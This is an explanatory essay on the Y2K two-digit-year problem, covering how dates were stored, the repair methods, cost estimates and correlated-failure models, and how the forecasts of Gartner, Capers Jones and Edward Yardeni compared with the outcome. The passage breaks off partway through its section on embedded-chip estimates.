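# The Year 2000 Computer Problem as a Test of Forecasting Unprecedented, Simultaneous Technology Failures

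## The two-digit year and why its failures could coincide

The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, was a fault in the way computers recorded dates. From the 1950s on, programmers commonly stored only the last two digits of a year, so that 57 stood for 1957 and the program supplied the "19". At the rollover, midnight on 31 December 1999, any program that still followed this rule would read the new year, 00, as 1900, and some of its calculations would go wrong.

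Two-digit years were so common that people feared failures in banks, power stations, telephone networks and government offices at about the same time. Governments and firms spent several hundred billion dollars finding and repairing or replacing systems with the date fault before it caused harm. Few serious failures followed. People still dispute what would have happened without the repairs. Some think the work averted a disaster, while others think the forecasters overstated the danger. Nobody could settle the question beforehand by looking at an earlier case, because there had been none.

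### Why programmers dropped the century, and who objected

Early business computers read their data from punched cards that held 80 characters each. In *You've got to be Kidding!* (1997), Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant who became the best-known Y2K campaigner, explained why programmers shortened dates. A customer's name, address, birth date, account number and balance could already overflow one card, and writing 23/01/1955 as 230155 saved four characters, including two for the century. Using a second card required a more complicated program or a bigger machine, and clients refused to pay for digits that nobody would need for thirty years. Programmers, many of them under thirty, assumed that someone would replace their code long before then. But firms kept both the code and the date format, and in 1997 programmers were still writing new software with two-digit years.

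Programmers could use four-digit years almost from the start. Robert Bemer, an IBM programmer who helped create the business language COBOL, ran into the two-digit problem in 1958 while working on genealogical records for a group of Mormons, who needed dates from more than one century. Time's *The History And The Hype* reported in January 1999 that Bemer devised a COBOL feature that let programmers declare a four-digit year, but hardly anyone used it. IBM built two-digit years into its System/360 computers, which dominated the industry in the 1960s, and two-digit years became normal programming practice.

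Bemer's published warnings were milder than their later reputation suggests. Time counted his 1971 article as the earliest in print. *What's the Date?* (1971), published in the Honeywell Computer Journal, is mostly an argument for writing dates in the order year, month, day, with several pages of calendars. The warning is in a note on a new American standard that let users shorten the year to two digits or even one. Bemer's advice there is to use "extreme caution" when machines are to process such dates, and he does not mention the year 2000. In 1979 he told programmers more bluntly to keep the first two digits because a program "may well fail from ambiguity". He had also tried to interest the US government, and the Online Archive of California's *Guide to the Robert (Bob) Bemer papers* records his unsuccessful campaign to have the Nixon administration declare 1970 "The Year of the Computer".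 Around 1974 the Pentagon promised to adopt dates that would still work after the century ended, but it did nothing.

De Jager noticed the fault in 1977, on his first job at IBM, when he typed 77 while entering the date in a banking system. Time reported that his manager laughed and told him not to worry. He did not worry about it for more than a decade. His first article on the subject, in March 1993, drew little attention. The second appeared that September in the trade paper Computerworld as "Doomsday 2000". He told IT World Canada that the headline was not his own. By 1995 he was giving more than 85 lectures a year.

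Governments moved later still. In 1996 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan commissioned a study from the Congressional Research Service and pressed President Clinton to put someone in charge of the problem. According to Smith's *Y2K "Crisis"* (2023), the study helped persuade Clinton to set up the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, but not until 1998. The Senate formed a special committee in April of that year, forty years after Bemer's discovery and twenty months before the deadline.

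### Three faults in simple arithmetic

A program finds someone's age by subtracting the birth year from the current year. IBM's *The Year 2000 and 2-Digit Dates* (1998), a planning guide for the company's customers, gives the example of a person born on 10 November 1961, who turns 39 on 10 November 2000. Four-digit years give 2000 − 1961 = 39, but two-digit years give 00 − 61 = −61. A negative age looks wrong, but a program that does not expect a minus sign will generally drop it, leaving 61, a believable age. For anyone born in the 1900s, such a program turns a true age *a* into 100 − *a*. An 80-year-old becomes 20, and only a 50-year-old's age is still correct. If the program then stores the result in a database, a search for impossible ages will not find it.

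Suppose a shop's terminal joins the two-digit year and the month into one number, and accepts a card if its expiry number is at least as large as today's. In November 1999, the terminal refuses a card valid until March 2000 because 0003 is less than 9911. After the rollover, the same rule accepts expired items. In January 2000, a medicine that expired in December 1999 passes because 9912 is greater than 0001. Checks on future dates, like the card check, could fail years before the rollover. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International who kept a long record of computer failures, noted in *Computer-Related Risks* (2000) that a colleague remembered a 1975 Computerworld article about programs that made projections 25 years ahead and had started to fail.

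Sorting by two-digit years can put records in the wrong order even when every stored number is correct. For example, if three payments are stored by year, month and day as 991230, 991231 and 000101, an ascending sort puts the payment of 1 January 2000 first. A program that treats the last record as the newest will then report the customer's position as of 31 December and file the January payment as the oldest.

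There were also two smaller date problems. Some programmers had used 99 as a code for "no expiry date", so their programs could misread the year 1999 as that code. Others knew that century years are not leap years but had forgotten the exception for years divisible by 400, so their programs would skip 29 February 2000.

### Expansion, windowing and the 28-year shift

De Jager conceded that practically any programmer could correct one of these calculations. The laborious part was finding them, which every method of repair had to do first. He calculated that at a company with 100 million lines of code, which was not unusual, one person reading a line per second during ordinary office hours would need just over 13 years to read them all. Searching for the word "date" would miss many of the dates because programmers had followed no rule in naming them. De Jager gave "Snowball" as an example of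 a bad name.

Date expansion is the thorough method. The programmer converts each stored year to four digits, so that 981031, for 31 October 1998, becomes 19981031. Dates then sort correctly, and anyone can read them. However, every file, program, screen and form that handles the date must change too. If an outside partner has not yet converted, someone must write a bridging program to translate between the two formats, and later judge when it is safe to remove. *Strategies for Solving the Y2K Problem*, an article for programmers from May 1998, rated expansion the slowest and riskiest choice, because a team could easily overlook an interface. It advised organisations with large systems and no work under way by then to expand dates only where they had no alternative.

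Windowing does not change the stored data. Wherever the program uses a date, the programmer adds a few lines of code that determine the century from a cut-off called the pivot year. ESJ's *Windowing as a Y2K solution* (1999) described the rule: two-digit years at or above the pivot belong to the 1900s and the rest to the 2000s. With a pivot of 50, 68 becomes 1968 and 13 becomes 2013. A fixed window has a permanent pivot, while a sliding window moves its pivot forward with the current date. Windowing was cheaper than expansion and became the most common repair.

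Windowing's weaknesses follow from the missing digits. No window can span more than a hundred years, so windowing could not have helped Mary Bandar of Winona, Minnesota, who was invited to kindergarten in 1992, at the age of 104, because a database stored her birth year only as 88. Two repaired systems with different pivots will also interpret some dates differently. A system with a pivot of 40 reads 45 as 1945, while one with a pivot of 50 reads it as 2045, and each will pass its own tests. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, listed this mismatch among the faults still to come, along with failures as the pivot years approached.

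The 28-year shift, a form of what the trade called encapsulation, subtracts 28 from every year in the data. Between 1901 and 2099 the calendar repeats every 28 years, because leap years come every four years and a week has seven days. So 31 October 1998 becomes 701031, which was also a Saturday, and 2000 becomes 1972, which was also a leap year. The program can keep sorting and scheduling with the shifted dates while added code restores the 28 years on screens and reports. ESJ's *Debunking Encapsulation* (1998) objected that the method was no quicker and no less invasive than expansion, though vendors sold it to firms that feared they had run out of time. Any program or partner that reads the file without the translation will be wrong by 28 years, and the sorting fault returns in 2028, when the shifted year reaches 00.

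### What the repairs cost

The Senate committee collected the main estimates of what organisations had spent. Gartner Group and International Data Corporation were commercial research firms.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Billions of US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | 8.34 |
| Department of Commerce | US government and business | about 100 |
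| International Data Corporation | United States | 134 |
| Gartner Group | United States | 150–225 |
| International Data Corporation | World | 320 |
| A Newsweek journalist | World | 500 |

Even among the figures for the United States, the highest is more than twice the lowest. The committee found no agreed method of costing and thought the world total might never be known. Many organisations estimated their costs at a dollar per line of code, a rule that de Jager had called very rough. Time estimated that 1.2 trillion lines needed checking. At a dollar a line, that would cost $1.2 trillion, more than double the largest sum in the table.

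Estimators also had to decide what counted as Y2K spending. A firm that replaced an old accounting system in 1998 removed the date fault, but it also got a better system that it would have bought eventually. The Department of Commerce noted that some of the spending was investment of this kind made early, and the committee added that much of the money was already in computing budgets. Counting whole replacement projects gives a larger total than counting only the extra cost of the date repair. The published totals do not separate the two, so they are a poor guide to what the world gave up to deal with Y2K.

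Forecasts made before the work was done varied even more widely. De Jager's estimate of the worldwide cost rose from $50–75 billion in 1993 to more than $600 billion in 1997, and Neumann recorded other estimates above $1 trillion. People who quote a single cost for Y2K are often repeating one of these forecasts.

### Independent, cascading and common-mode failure

Thousands of small date errors cause a disaster only if enough of them have serious effects at once, which depends on how the failures are related. Two failures are independent if one does not change the chance of the other, so the chance of both is the product of their separate chances. A cascading failure spreads because one system depends on another that has stopped working, as when a power cut shuts down a telephone exchange and shops connected to it can no longer reach the bank. In a common-mode failure, several systems fail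 from one shared cause, even if none affects another. Cascades and shared causes both produce correlated failures, which coincide more often than independent ones would.

Neumann recorded an almost pure case of common-mode failure. At midnight on New Year's Eve 1996, the computers at the Tiwai Point aluminium smelter in New Zealand all shut down because their program did not allow for the 366th day of a leap year. Two hours later, at midnight in Tasmania, the Bell Bay smelter stopped as well. Both smelters ran a program written by Comalco staff, and neither failure caused the other. At Tiwai Point, five smelting cells overheated beyond repair, and replacing them cost more than NZ$1 million.

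Y2K threatened to combine the two forms of failure. The IBM guide described how a fault could occur at any level of a firm's hardware and software, and how bad data could then spread to other firms over network connections. A company whose own programs worked might still receive wrong dates from a supplier, and many such cascades might begin on the same night.

A shared cause also defeats the engineer's usual protection, which is to install a spare. Suppose that each of two units fails with probability 0.001 over some period. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million. Reliability engineers allow for shared causes with the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each unit's failures comes from a cause that strikes every unit together. If Q is the failure probability of one unit, then

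P(both fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

If a tenth of failures share a cause (β = 0.1), the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081. The pair then fails together about once in ten thousand, a hundred times as often as if failures were independent, and nearly all of that probability comes from the first term. Adding a third identical unit barely changes the result, because the shared cause disables all three.

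A backup computer with a copy of the main computer's software makes the same two-digit comparison on the same night, so for the date fault β is close to 1 and the backup gives almost no protection. A computer running a different program would be a better backup, and a clerk with a paper ledger would be better still. β is much harder to guess for a whole economy. Programmers in unconnected firms shared the habit of using two-digit years, which raises β, but they used dates for different purposes, which lowers it. A wrong century in a page heading is a nuisance, but in a billing run it can stop a business. Engineers normally estimate β by counting the times spare units have failed together, but there were no past cases to count for the rollover.

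### What forecasters had to go on

As Neumann pointed out, no clock or date programs existed in 1900, so forecasters had no record of a worldwide rollover to check their predictions against. They did have the code, test results, and a long list of earlier date faults.

Organisations could in principle inspect their code, but few knew what they owned. De Jager reported that companies took three to six months, sometimes longer, just to find out how many lines of code they had, and witnesses told the Senate committee that many firms and agencies had found their inventories inaccurate or missing. Embedded systems, the small computers built into equipment such as pumps and lifts, were even harder to examine, and estimates of how many would fail dropped more than a thousandfold during 1999.

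Anyone could run a crude test by setting a clock forward or typing 00 into a date field. Smith recounts that in 1993 a US missile warning system malfunctioned when its operators moved its clocks to 1 January 2000. Such tests proved that the fault was real and affected important machines, but they revealed less about how systems would work together. Neumann warned in September 1998 that local testing was inadequate and that testing everything together was often impossible. Some systems had passed with their clocks set forward, then collapsed when their owners set the clocks back.

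Earlier date faults were the closest thing to a track record. Tandem computers, which ran cash machines and shop payment terminals, failed at 3 p.m. local time on 1 November 1992. The failures began in New Zealand and moved west through the time zones for four hours, but engineers found the error and issued a fix before they reached Europe. In 1989 a hospital system in Washington collapsed on the day its count of days since 1 January 1900 reached 32,768, one more than its memory field could hold, and staff worked by hand for a long period. A Pennsylvania lottery could not determine its winners for three days after New Year 1990. Most entries in Neumann's list are likewise real, embarrassing failures that ended within hours or days.

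A forecaster could reasonably find that reassuring. The Tandem case also suggested that countries farther west would get some warning, since the rollover would arrive one time zone at a time. But each of these faults had struck a single product or site while the rest of the industry worked normally, and the vendor could put its best people on the problem. At the rollover, every vendor might need the same scarce programmers on the same morning, and no earlier fault had tested repairs under those conditions.

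There was good evidence about whether a given program would fail, but little about how many important programs would fail together. In MIT Technology Review's *Why 2K?* (1999), a columnist who expected "a few pretty bad situations" but no catastrophe admitted that, deep down, "nobody knows". Anyone estimating the total for an industry or country had to extrapolate from single programs by making assumptions.

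## How consultants and economists forecast the damage: Gartner, Capers Jones and Edward Yardeni

The best-known forecasters of the total damage used different methods. Gartner Group estimated the cost of repairing the world's code by the line, then surveyed companies on the progress of their repairs. Capers Jones, who ran a software measurement firm in Massachusetts, started from the amount of software in use and the rate at which earlier projects had gone wrong. Edward Yardeni, a Wall Street economist, read government progress reports and estimated the probability of a recession.

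### Gartner's price per line

In 1996 Gartner estimated that repairs would cost $600 billion worldwide. According to Washington Technology's *Is the Price Right?* (1996), its analysts assumed that organisations would pay people to check and rewrite every line of code they owned. They took 575 billion lines in service and a price of $1.10 a line:

575 billion × $1.10 = $632.5 billion

The price per line was a fair guess for its time. QSM, a firm that models software projects, simulated the cost of date repairs and got an average of $1.09 a line. But its estimates ranged from $0.36 to $3.19, which would put the total for Gartner's 575 billion lines anywhere from $207 billion to $1.8 trillion.

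Charles Billingsley, an analyst at the rival research firm Input, objected that about 80 per cent of date routines play no part in calculations and could stay as they were, which would cut the bill to $120 billion. Bruce Hall of Gartner replied that a company must pay for the search before it knows which routines to leave alone. He also disputed the 80 per cent. His evidence came from one client, which had found about a million date routines in 55 million lines of code and thought that 75 per cent of them might need repair. Input forecast a bill of $56 billion, less than a tenth of Gartner's figure. It assumed that the thousand largest corporations would spend half of that and everyone else the other half.

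### Gartner's readiness survey

By 1998 Gartner was forecasting failures as well as costs. Lou Marcoccio, its research director for Y2K, explained the method to senators that October, in testimony included in the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Small Businesses to Global Corporations* (1999). Gartner surveyed 15,000 companies and government agencies in 87 countries, and Computerworld's *Gartner's global Y2K survey finds widespread disruptions likely* reported that it repeated the survey every three months. Analysts rated each organisation from level 0, meaning it had not begun work, to level V. An organisation at level III had repaired a fifth of its mission-critical systems, and one that had completed level IV had repaired them all. Gartner called a system mission-critical if its failure would stop production, endanger health, lose the organisation considerable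 revenue or many customers, or lead to a major lawsuit.

The analysts then compared companies' progress with the time left. A mid-size organisation, with 2,000 to 20,000 employees, took 30 months on average to repair its mission-critical systems, so it needed to start by July 1997 to finish before the rollover. Gartner had found that 50 per cent of companies had not started in April 1997 and 30 per cent had still not started that November. By the 30-month rule, between 30 and 50 per cent of companies had missed the July start date. Gartner expected half of all companies to finish their critical systems by 2000, roughly in line with that estimate.

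Gartner used readiness and the record of earlier failures to estimate what share of organisations would suffer at least one mission-critical failure. It sorted industries and countries separately into four groups.

| Share expected to have a mission-critical failure | Examples of industries | Examples of countries |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Banking, insurance, pharmaceuticals | United States, Canada, Australia |
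| 33% | Telecommunications, retail, aerospace | France, Brazil, Finland |
| 50% | Power, water, oil, transport | Germany, Japan, Mexico |
| 66% | Health care, education, food processing | Russia, China, India |

The shares suggest more disruption than Marcoccio expected, because a single failure was enough to count and he thought only 10 per cent of failures would last three days or longer. If each affected American organisation had one critical failure, and a tenth of those lasted that long, 1.5 per cent of organisations would lose a critical system for three days or more, or 6.6 per cent in the worst group. When the committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, worried that people would hear "three days" and relax, Marcoccio answered that there would be many millions of failures worldwide, so a tenth of them was a very large number. He put the cost of recovering from one failure at $20,000 to $3.5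 million, and the worldwide cost of Y2K at $1–2 trillion, of which computing departments would spend $300–600 billion. He expected only isolated and minor trouble for American power and telephone services.

In February 1999, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, repeated Gartner's range of $20,000 to $3.5 million but gave 3 to 15 days as the *average* time to recover. Marcoccio had told the same committee four months earlier that nine in ten failures would end sooner than that. Unless Gartner had since revised its estimate, the report gave the recovery time for the slowest tenth of failures as the average for all of them.

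The committee also distrusted self-reported data like Gartner's, and compared self-reporting to letting students grade their own tests. It still cited Gartner on hospitals and foreign oil suppliers because it had little else. A smaller survey shows why self-reports were hard to use. According to Tech Monitor, the consultant Howard Rubin asked 100 large American companies about their progress, and 82 per cent called their own Y2K spending inadequate, but 87 per cent expected more than half of their systems to be ready by January 1999. The committee's leaders wrote that they could not predict what would happen on 1 January 2000 because "the data simply does not exist".

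Gartner's forecast of timing deserves more credit than it usually gets. Marcoccio expected the few faulty embedded chips to fail mostly at midnight on 31 December 1999, but he thought business software would fail whenever it first handled a date beyond 1999, or when a quarterly or yearly job ran. He therefore expected failures to increase in 1999, peak in 2000, drop off in 2001 and mostly end by 2003. In Route Fifty's *Beat the Clock* (1999), Gartner predicted that 25 per cent of all errors would appear in 1999, with a surge from July, when many organisations began a new financial year, and that only about 10 per cent would appear in the two weeks after 1 January 2000.

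If that was right, the faults had a common cause but would not all occur at once, and programmers could deal with many of them in turn. This weakened the case for a sudden collapse. Gartner drew a gloomier conclusion and urged the Senate to prepare for more than three years of failures.

### Capers Jones: software size and past mistakes

Lines of code are a poor measure of work because the same task takes more lines in some languages than in others. Strassmann (1997) pointed out in *Numbers Add Up to a Bigger Year 2000 Disaster* that a task requiring 200 to 450 lines in assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions, may take only 15 to 40 in the more modern language Smalltalk. Jones instead counted function points, which measure what a program does for its users, regardless of the programming language.

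Jones's 1997 book on the costs of Y2K, which Tech Monitor summarised, put the American stock of software at 36 million applications containing 1.7 billion function points. He estimated that 8 per cent of them were sensitive to dates, from about 5 per cent in manufacturing to 11 per cent in wholesale and retail, and that a repair would cost $534 per function point. His estimate for the initial repairs follows from these averages:

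1.7 billion × 0.08 = 136 million function points

136 million × $534 = $72.6 billion

Jones's full American total was $277 billion, because he added such things as database repairs and lawsuits. Strassmann, an economist who studied computing costs, considered Jones the only credible source because he disclosed his assumptions, and used his figures to build a similar total:

| Item | Billions of US dollars |
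|---|---|
| Repairs to professionally managed software | 70 |
| Repairs to programs that staff wrote for themselves | 24 |
| Database checks and repairs | 60 |
| Test libraries | 10 |
| Correcting hasty repairs after 2000 | 10 |
| Hardware | 20 |
| Litigation | 100 |
| Total | 294 |

Because Jones itemised his cost estimate, its weak parts are easy to see. He had long experience of measuring software repairs, but he had no record of mass lawsuits over a date fault, and litigation made up a third of his total. He warned that litigation costs could be much larger.

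Jones used the software industry's history to forecast how much work would remain at the deadline. In a study of software lawsuits, Jones (2000) noted that most large projects run late, go over budget or are cancelled. Umpleby, a management scholar at George Washington University, recalled Barry Boehm's finding that the projects that finish late are mainly those that start late, and Fred Brooks's law that adding people to a software project delays it. Both applied to organisations that had started late on Y2K and were now adding people.

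In April 1998 Jones sent Bemer a paper that applied this history to Y2K. The paper and their emails appear in Jones and Bemer's *Hidden, Encoded, and Encrypted Dates* (1998). Jones estimated that 12 million American applications needed date repairs and that 2 million would not get them in time. The country had about 2 million software workers, and Y2K alone required about 342,000 more. Work on the euro, Europe's new currency, and the ordinary backlog raised the shortage above 700,000.

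Jones also allowed for errors introduced by the repairs themselves. On average, about 7 per cent of updates to American software introduced a new error, and he thought the rate might exceed 15 per cent where programmers were also changing a program for the euro. If the other 10 million applications each received one update, about 700,000 would return to service with a new error. Jones expected emergency repairs to take up much of the first five years of the new century. He called his count of affected applications partly speculative, with a large margin of error.

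These calculations estimate how many programs would be faulty on a given date, but not how many of those programs matter, and Jones had no comparable history from which to estimate that. He described possible failures, including the loss of power, telephones and air traffic control, but had no way to calculate the chance of a blackout from 2 million unrepaired applications. In *Executive risks from the year 2000 software date problem* (1999), Jones gave executives who did nothing a 55 per cent chance of a lawsuit, against 5 per cent for those who acted, but those odds depended on damage serious enough to sue over.

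### Edward Yardeni: recession odds and the oil shock

Yardeni forecast the effect on the wider economy, which Jones's method did not cover. In July 1997 he put the chance of a worldwide recession in 2000 at 30 per cent, and that November he told Congress it was 40 per cent. He raised it to 60 per cent in March 1998 in an online book, *Year 2000 Recession?* (Yardeni, 1998). He expected the recession to last at least a year and American output to fall by at least 4 per cent.

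Yardeni based the last increase mainly on the US government's quarterly reports on its own repairs, which showed slow progress. He had no similar reports for business. He assumed that most large corporations would be ready, but that the government's pace was more typical than exceptional. He added that government at all levels accounted for 17.5 per cent of American output, so a few failing agencies might be enough to cause a recession even if everyone else was ready.

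Yardeni's best argument was that organisations short of time repaired the systems they considered critical and left the rest, but a system that seemed minor to its owner might be essential to a customer. Each organisation chose for itself, and nobody was checking these choices across firms. Failures could cascade this way, though Yardeni had no data on how often one firm depended on a system that another had neglected.

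Yardeni based his estimate of the recession's size on the oil crisis of 1973–74. He reasoned that information, like oil, was a resource every industry needed, so he used the earlier fall in American output, 3.7 per cent over five quarters. An identical fall from 2000 would cost about $300 billion and return output to its level of early 1998. Yardeni described this as an economy whose damaged information systems could handle only the activity of three years before. But he used no facts about computers in the calculation, having taken the size of the fall from 1973 and then found the year to which it corresponded. In a worse case, with output and prices each down 5 per cent, the loss came to nearly $1 trillion.

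The two shocks would also end differently. A factory could not repair an oil shortage, which lasted for months and affected every user, but a firm with a broken billing program could correct it, write invoices by hand or copy another firm's solution. Even a perfect analogy would show how deep a recession might be but not how likely it was. Yardeni acknowledged that there was "nothing scientific" about his assessment, which expressed his own conviction and concern. Readers of news reports that quoted only the 60 per cent figure could not tell whether it came from an economic model.

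### Why the price per line fell

In 1996, when repairs cost $1 to $2 a line of code, forecasters expected the price to exceed $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national programmes with support from the United Nations and the World Bank, reported that the price instead fell to a few cents because automated tools had become very good at finding and correcting dates. Repairing Gartner's 575 billion lines would cost $2.3 trillion at $4 a line, but about $17 billion at 3 cents.

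The forecasters had assumed that repairs would be done by hand and that each person's output was fixed, so a shortage of people could only raise the price. But a high price also rewards anyone who can automate the work, and the same faulty date comparison appeared in millions of programs. By late 1998 the shortage seemed milder than Jones had feared. Computerworld described a trade association's survey of 100 firms that sold Y2K products and services. Only 12 per cent had all the work they could take on for the next six months, and only 37 per cent were meeting their sales projections.

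Actual spending did not fall nearly as far as the price per line. The International Y2K Cooperation Center estimated that private organisations alone had spent $200 billion. Many had done their repairs before the tools improved. Changing the code was also only part of the job. A tool that corrected code for 3 cents a line did not test whether a supplier's orders still arrived, and McKesson, an American drug distributor, told the Senate committee that at least 60 per cent of its effort would go into testing.

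Organisations facing the bill underestimated it. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes a House subcommittee's comparison of two cost estimates for the US federal government. In 1996 Gartner predicted $30 billion, and in 1997 the government's own budget office predicted $2.3 billion. The final figure was $8.34 billion, so Gartner was too high and the budget office too low, each by a factor of about 3.6.

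### The forecasts beside the outcome

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Gartner, 1996: repairs will cost $600 billion worldwide | Later estimates of $320–500 billion |
| Gartner, 1998: 15% of US companies and agencies will have a mission-critical failure | Hundreds of reported problems, most of them quickly corrected, but no count by company |
| Jones, 1998: 2 million US applications will miss the deadline | No count of unrepaired applications, but few serious failures |
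| Yardeni, 1998: 60% chance of a severe global recession | No such recession in 2000 |

The forecasters were probably least wrong about the number of faults in business software. Repair teams found many date errors, and they missed some. In ESJ's *Stalking the Y2K Phantom Menace* (1999), Jones reported that "a surprising number of missed leap years" were turning up in programs that companies thought they had fixed. By contrast, the International Y2K Cooperation Center found that equipment posed serious risks in only a small number of situations, and Gartner's low estimate for embedded chips proved much better than the popular ones.

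Their forecasts were less accurate about the speed of repair. The evidence in mid-1999 still supported them, since ESJ's *y2k world status update* (1999) found that the less-developed countries farthest behind had made little progress. The Senate committee later concluded that observers had underestimated how much work took place in the last two months of the year. Gartner's 30-month average came from organisations that had to find the faults for themselves. Late starters could use the pioneers' findings and better tools, and many set their clocks back, which postponed the repair but took very little time. Umpleby added that operators shut down a great deal of equipment for the rollover, so faults that mattered only at midnight had nothing to disrupt.

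The forecasts were most wrong about how much harm each remaining fault would do. In AgileConnection's *The Y2K Bust*, Jones estimated from audits of finished projects that every hundred repairs had left seven new, undetected defects. If he was even roughly right, an enormous number of faulty programs were running in January 2000 and causing little trouble. The damage was small even though the global network was nowhere near fully fixed, contrary to Yardeni's prediction that Y2K "will be a non-event only if the global network is fixed 100%". Some faults affected only a printed date or a report that nobody needed that week. The Senate committee found that for others, organisations had switched to manual operation or had extra staff waiting.

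Companies had no reason to publicise their failures, so Gartner's 15 per cent cannot be ruled out if nearly all the failures were brief. But Gartner's figures also imply that 1.5 per cent of firms would have lost a critical system for three days or more. Among the more than 5 million small American firms Bennett had spoken of, that would have meant about 75,000 cases. Firms could hardly have hidden that many from their customers.

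One quiet January cannot refute Yardeni's 60 per cent forecast, but the forecast can be scored. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. Yardeni's 60 per cent scores 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for a 50 per cent forecast. His first estimate of 30 per cent would have scored 0.09. His forecast got worse over eight months of reading progress reports because they measured unfinished repairs and contained little information about how much damage an unfinished repair would do.

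### The defence, and who gained from alarm

Jones (2000), in *How the Internet Reduced Y2K Damages*, argued that the Y2K threat was real and that repair teams had contained it by sharing information online. He estimated that by early 1999 at least 500 major websites held a million pages on the subject, including vendors' lists of which products were safe. He suggested that problems might have been at least ten times as common without the Internet.

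The sharing certainly happened, and it helps to explain why late starters caught up. But Jones gave no comparison to support the factor of ten. He also already knew about the Internet in April 1998, when he emailed Bemer his forecast of 2 million unrepaired applications. If the Internet made that much difference, he had failed to account for it in his forecast.

A more general defence is that alarming forecasts can prevent the failures they predict, because frightened managers pay for repairs. Umpleby listed this among the reasons Y2K was so hard to predict. But the forecasters had already counted on many repairs. Gartner assumed that half of all companies would finish in time, Jones that programmers would repair five applications in six, and Yardeni that most systems would be ready. Each expected serious trouble from the rest. The defence therefore works only if alarm persuaded the laggards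 to repair much more than the forecasters had assumed, and if the laggards' systems would otherwise have failed badly.

Critics had questioned the forecasters' motives from the start. In 1996 Billingsley told Washington Technology that Y2K was "to a certain extent" a "sky-is-falling scare" that profited both the media and companies selling repairs. QSM contrasted consultants' worldwide estimates of $300 billion to $1.2 trillion with the much smaller sums that organisations doing the repairs expected to spend. Gartner and Jones both had a financial interest in how seriously executives took the problem. Gartner sold advice on Y2K, and in his Senate testimony Marcoccio recommended that companies assess their risks with CORE, a Gartner method. Jones's firm sold software measurement and consulting.

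This is a good reason to check their assumptions, but it does not show that they skewed their numbers on purpose. Gartner's estimate for embedded chips was far below other figures circulating at the time, and a firm intent on frightening clients would have had little reason to publish it. Yardeni sold no repairs and had been one of Wall Street's most vocal optimists about share prices for more than ten years, yet his forecast was among the gloomiest. The budget office's estimate was too low by as much as Gartner's was too high, which suggests that those who had to pay were no more reliable.

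Some of the pressure to exaggerate came from inside the organisations buying the repairs. Umpleby reported that the manager of a large British Y2K project privately expected only small effects. When senior executives became very concerned, he kept his opinion to himself because he needed their support to get the changes made.

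## The embedded-chip scare

Gartner, Jones and Yardeni worried mostly about office software, where a date fault might garble a bill or delay a payment. In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem warned that faults in embedded systems could affect public health and safety, whereas those in business systems could cause an organisation to lose control of its finances. Technicians had already found faults that needed repair in medical devices, water and electricity controls, runway lighting and building security.

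Engineers were used to single chips failing. A member of a Machine Design panel remarked that an electric company does not stop working because one control processor overheats. The fear was that a great many chips would fail at once. Tech Monitor reported that Andy Kyte, a research director at Gartner, told one of the firm's symposiums that embedded faults, unlike those in business software, would mostly stay hidden until 2000. Owners would have few small failures to learn from beforehand.

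### Chips that owners could not read or patch

*A Primer on Embedded Systems with a Focus on Year 2000 (Y2K)* (Berger, 1998) explained to electricity companies why they could seldom read the programs in their equipment the way an office programmer could read a faulty program. Most embedded systems run on a microcontroller, a single chip that holds the processor, the program, the data and sometimes a clock. When these are on separate chips, an engineer can clip instruments to the copper tracks between them and watch the data pass, but in a microcontroller the connections are inside the silicon. The manufacturer was unlikely to release the source code, the human-readable version of the program, and an outsider would need a lot of time and money to make sense of it anyway.

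Repair could be even harder. Cheap microcontrollers keep their program in read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite, and manufacturers often soldered the chip in place. Turley (1997), in *Year 2000 Leaves Programmers Unruffled*, expected that some owners would have to replace a whole circuit board to correct a date. Technicians could fix newer equipment with flash memory more easily by loading a corrected program on site. But Peterson (1999), in *Year-2000 Chip Danger Looms Large*, pointed out that some chips were deep under water or set in concrete. Some manufacturers had gone out of business, and others, according to IndustryWeek's *Far from the madding code*, no longer felt responsible for machines that had changed hands many times.

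There were also many chips to check. Martyn Thomas, who had led the international Y2K services of the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, mentioned an oil company with more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017).

### Fifty billion chips, devices or systems

Nobody had counted the world's embedded chips, and the best-known estimate was Gartner's. The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Year 2000 Issues* (1999), a report to the Senate committee, gives that estimate as 50 billion microchips, about 1 per cent of which would have Y2K failures. That makes 500 million faulty chips, but the board added that only about 25 million chips, in mission-critical systems, needed repair, or about one in 2,000 of all embedded chips.

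Other publications changed the number, the rate or what they counted. The New York Review of Books kept the figure of 50 billion chips but gave a failure rate for "devices and systems". RT Magazine's *Preparing for the Millennium*, an article about hospital equipment, applied a much higher rate to an even larger number.

| Source | What it counted | Number | Failure rate | Implied failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
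| Gartner, cited by the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board | Chips worldwide | 50 billion | 1% | 500 million |
| The New York Review of Books | Chips worldwide | 50 billion | 1–2% | 500 million–1 billion |
| FindLaw | Chips in the United States | 35 billion | 1–5% | 350 million–1.75 billion |
| RT Magazine | Systems worldwide | 70 billion | 7–8% | about 5 billion |
| British government, cited by Thomas | Systems worldwide | 7 billion | 5% | 350 million |

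Some of these differences probably arose because writers mistook counts of chips for counts of systems. McCormick reported in *The Hidden Threat of Embedded Systems* that manufacturers shipped over 7 billion microprocessors and microcontrollers in 1996. The British figure for that year looks like the same number, relabelled as systems. RT Magazine's figure of 70 billion systems matches Peterson's figure for all the chips made since 1972, many of which must have been scrapped by 1999.

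The label matters because one machine can contain many chips. If each of *n* chips has an independent chance *p* of a date fault, then

P(at least one faulty chip) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

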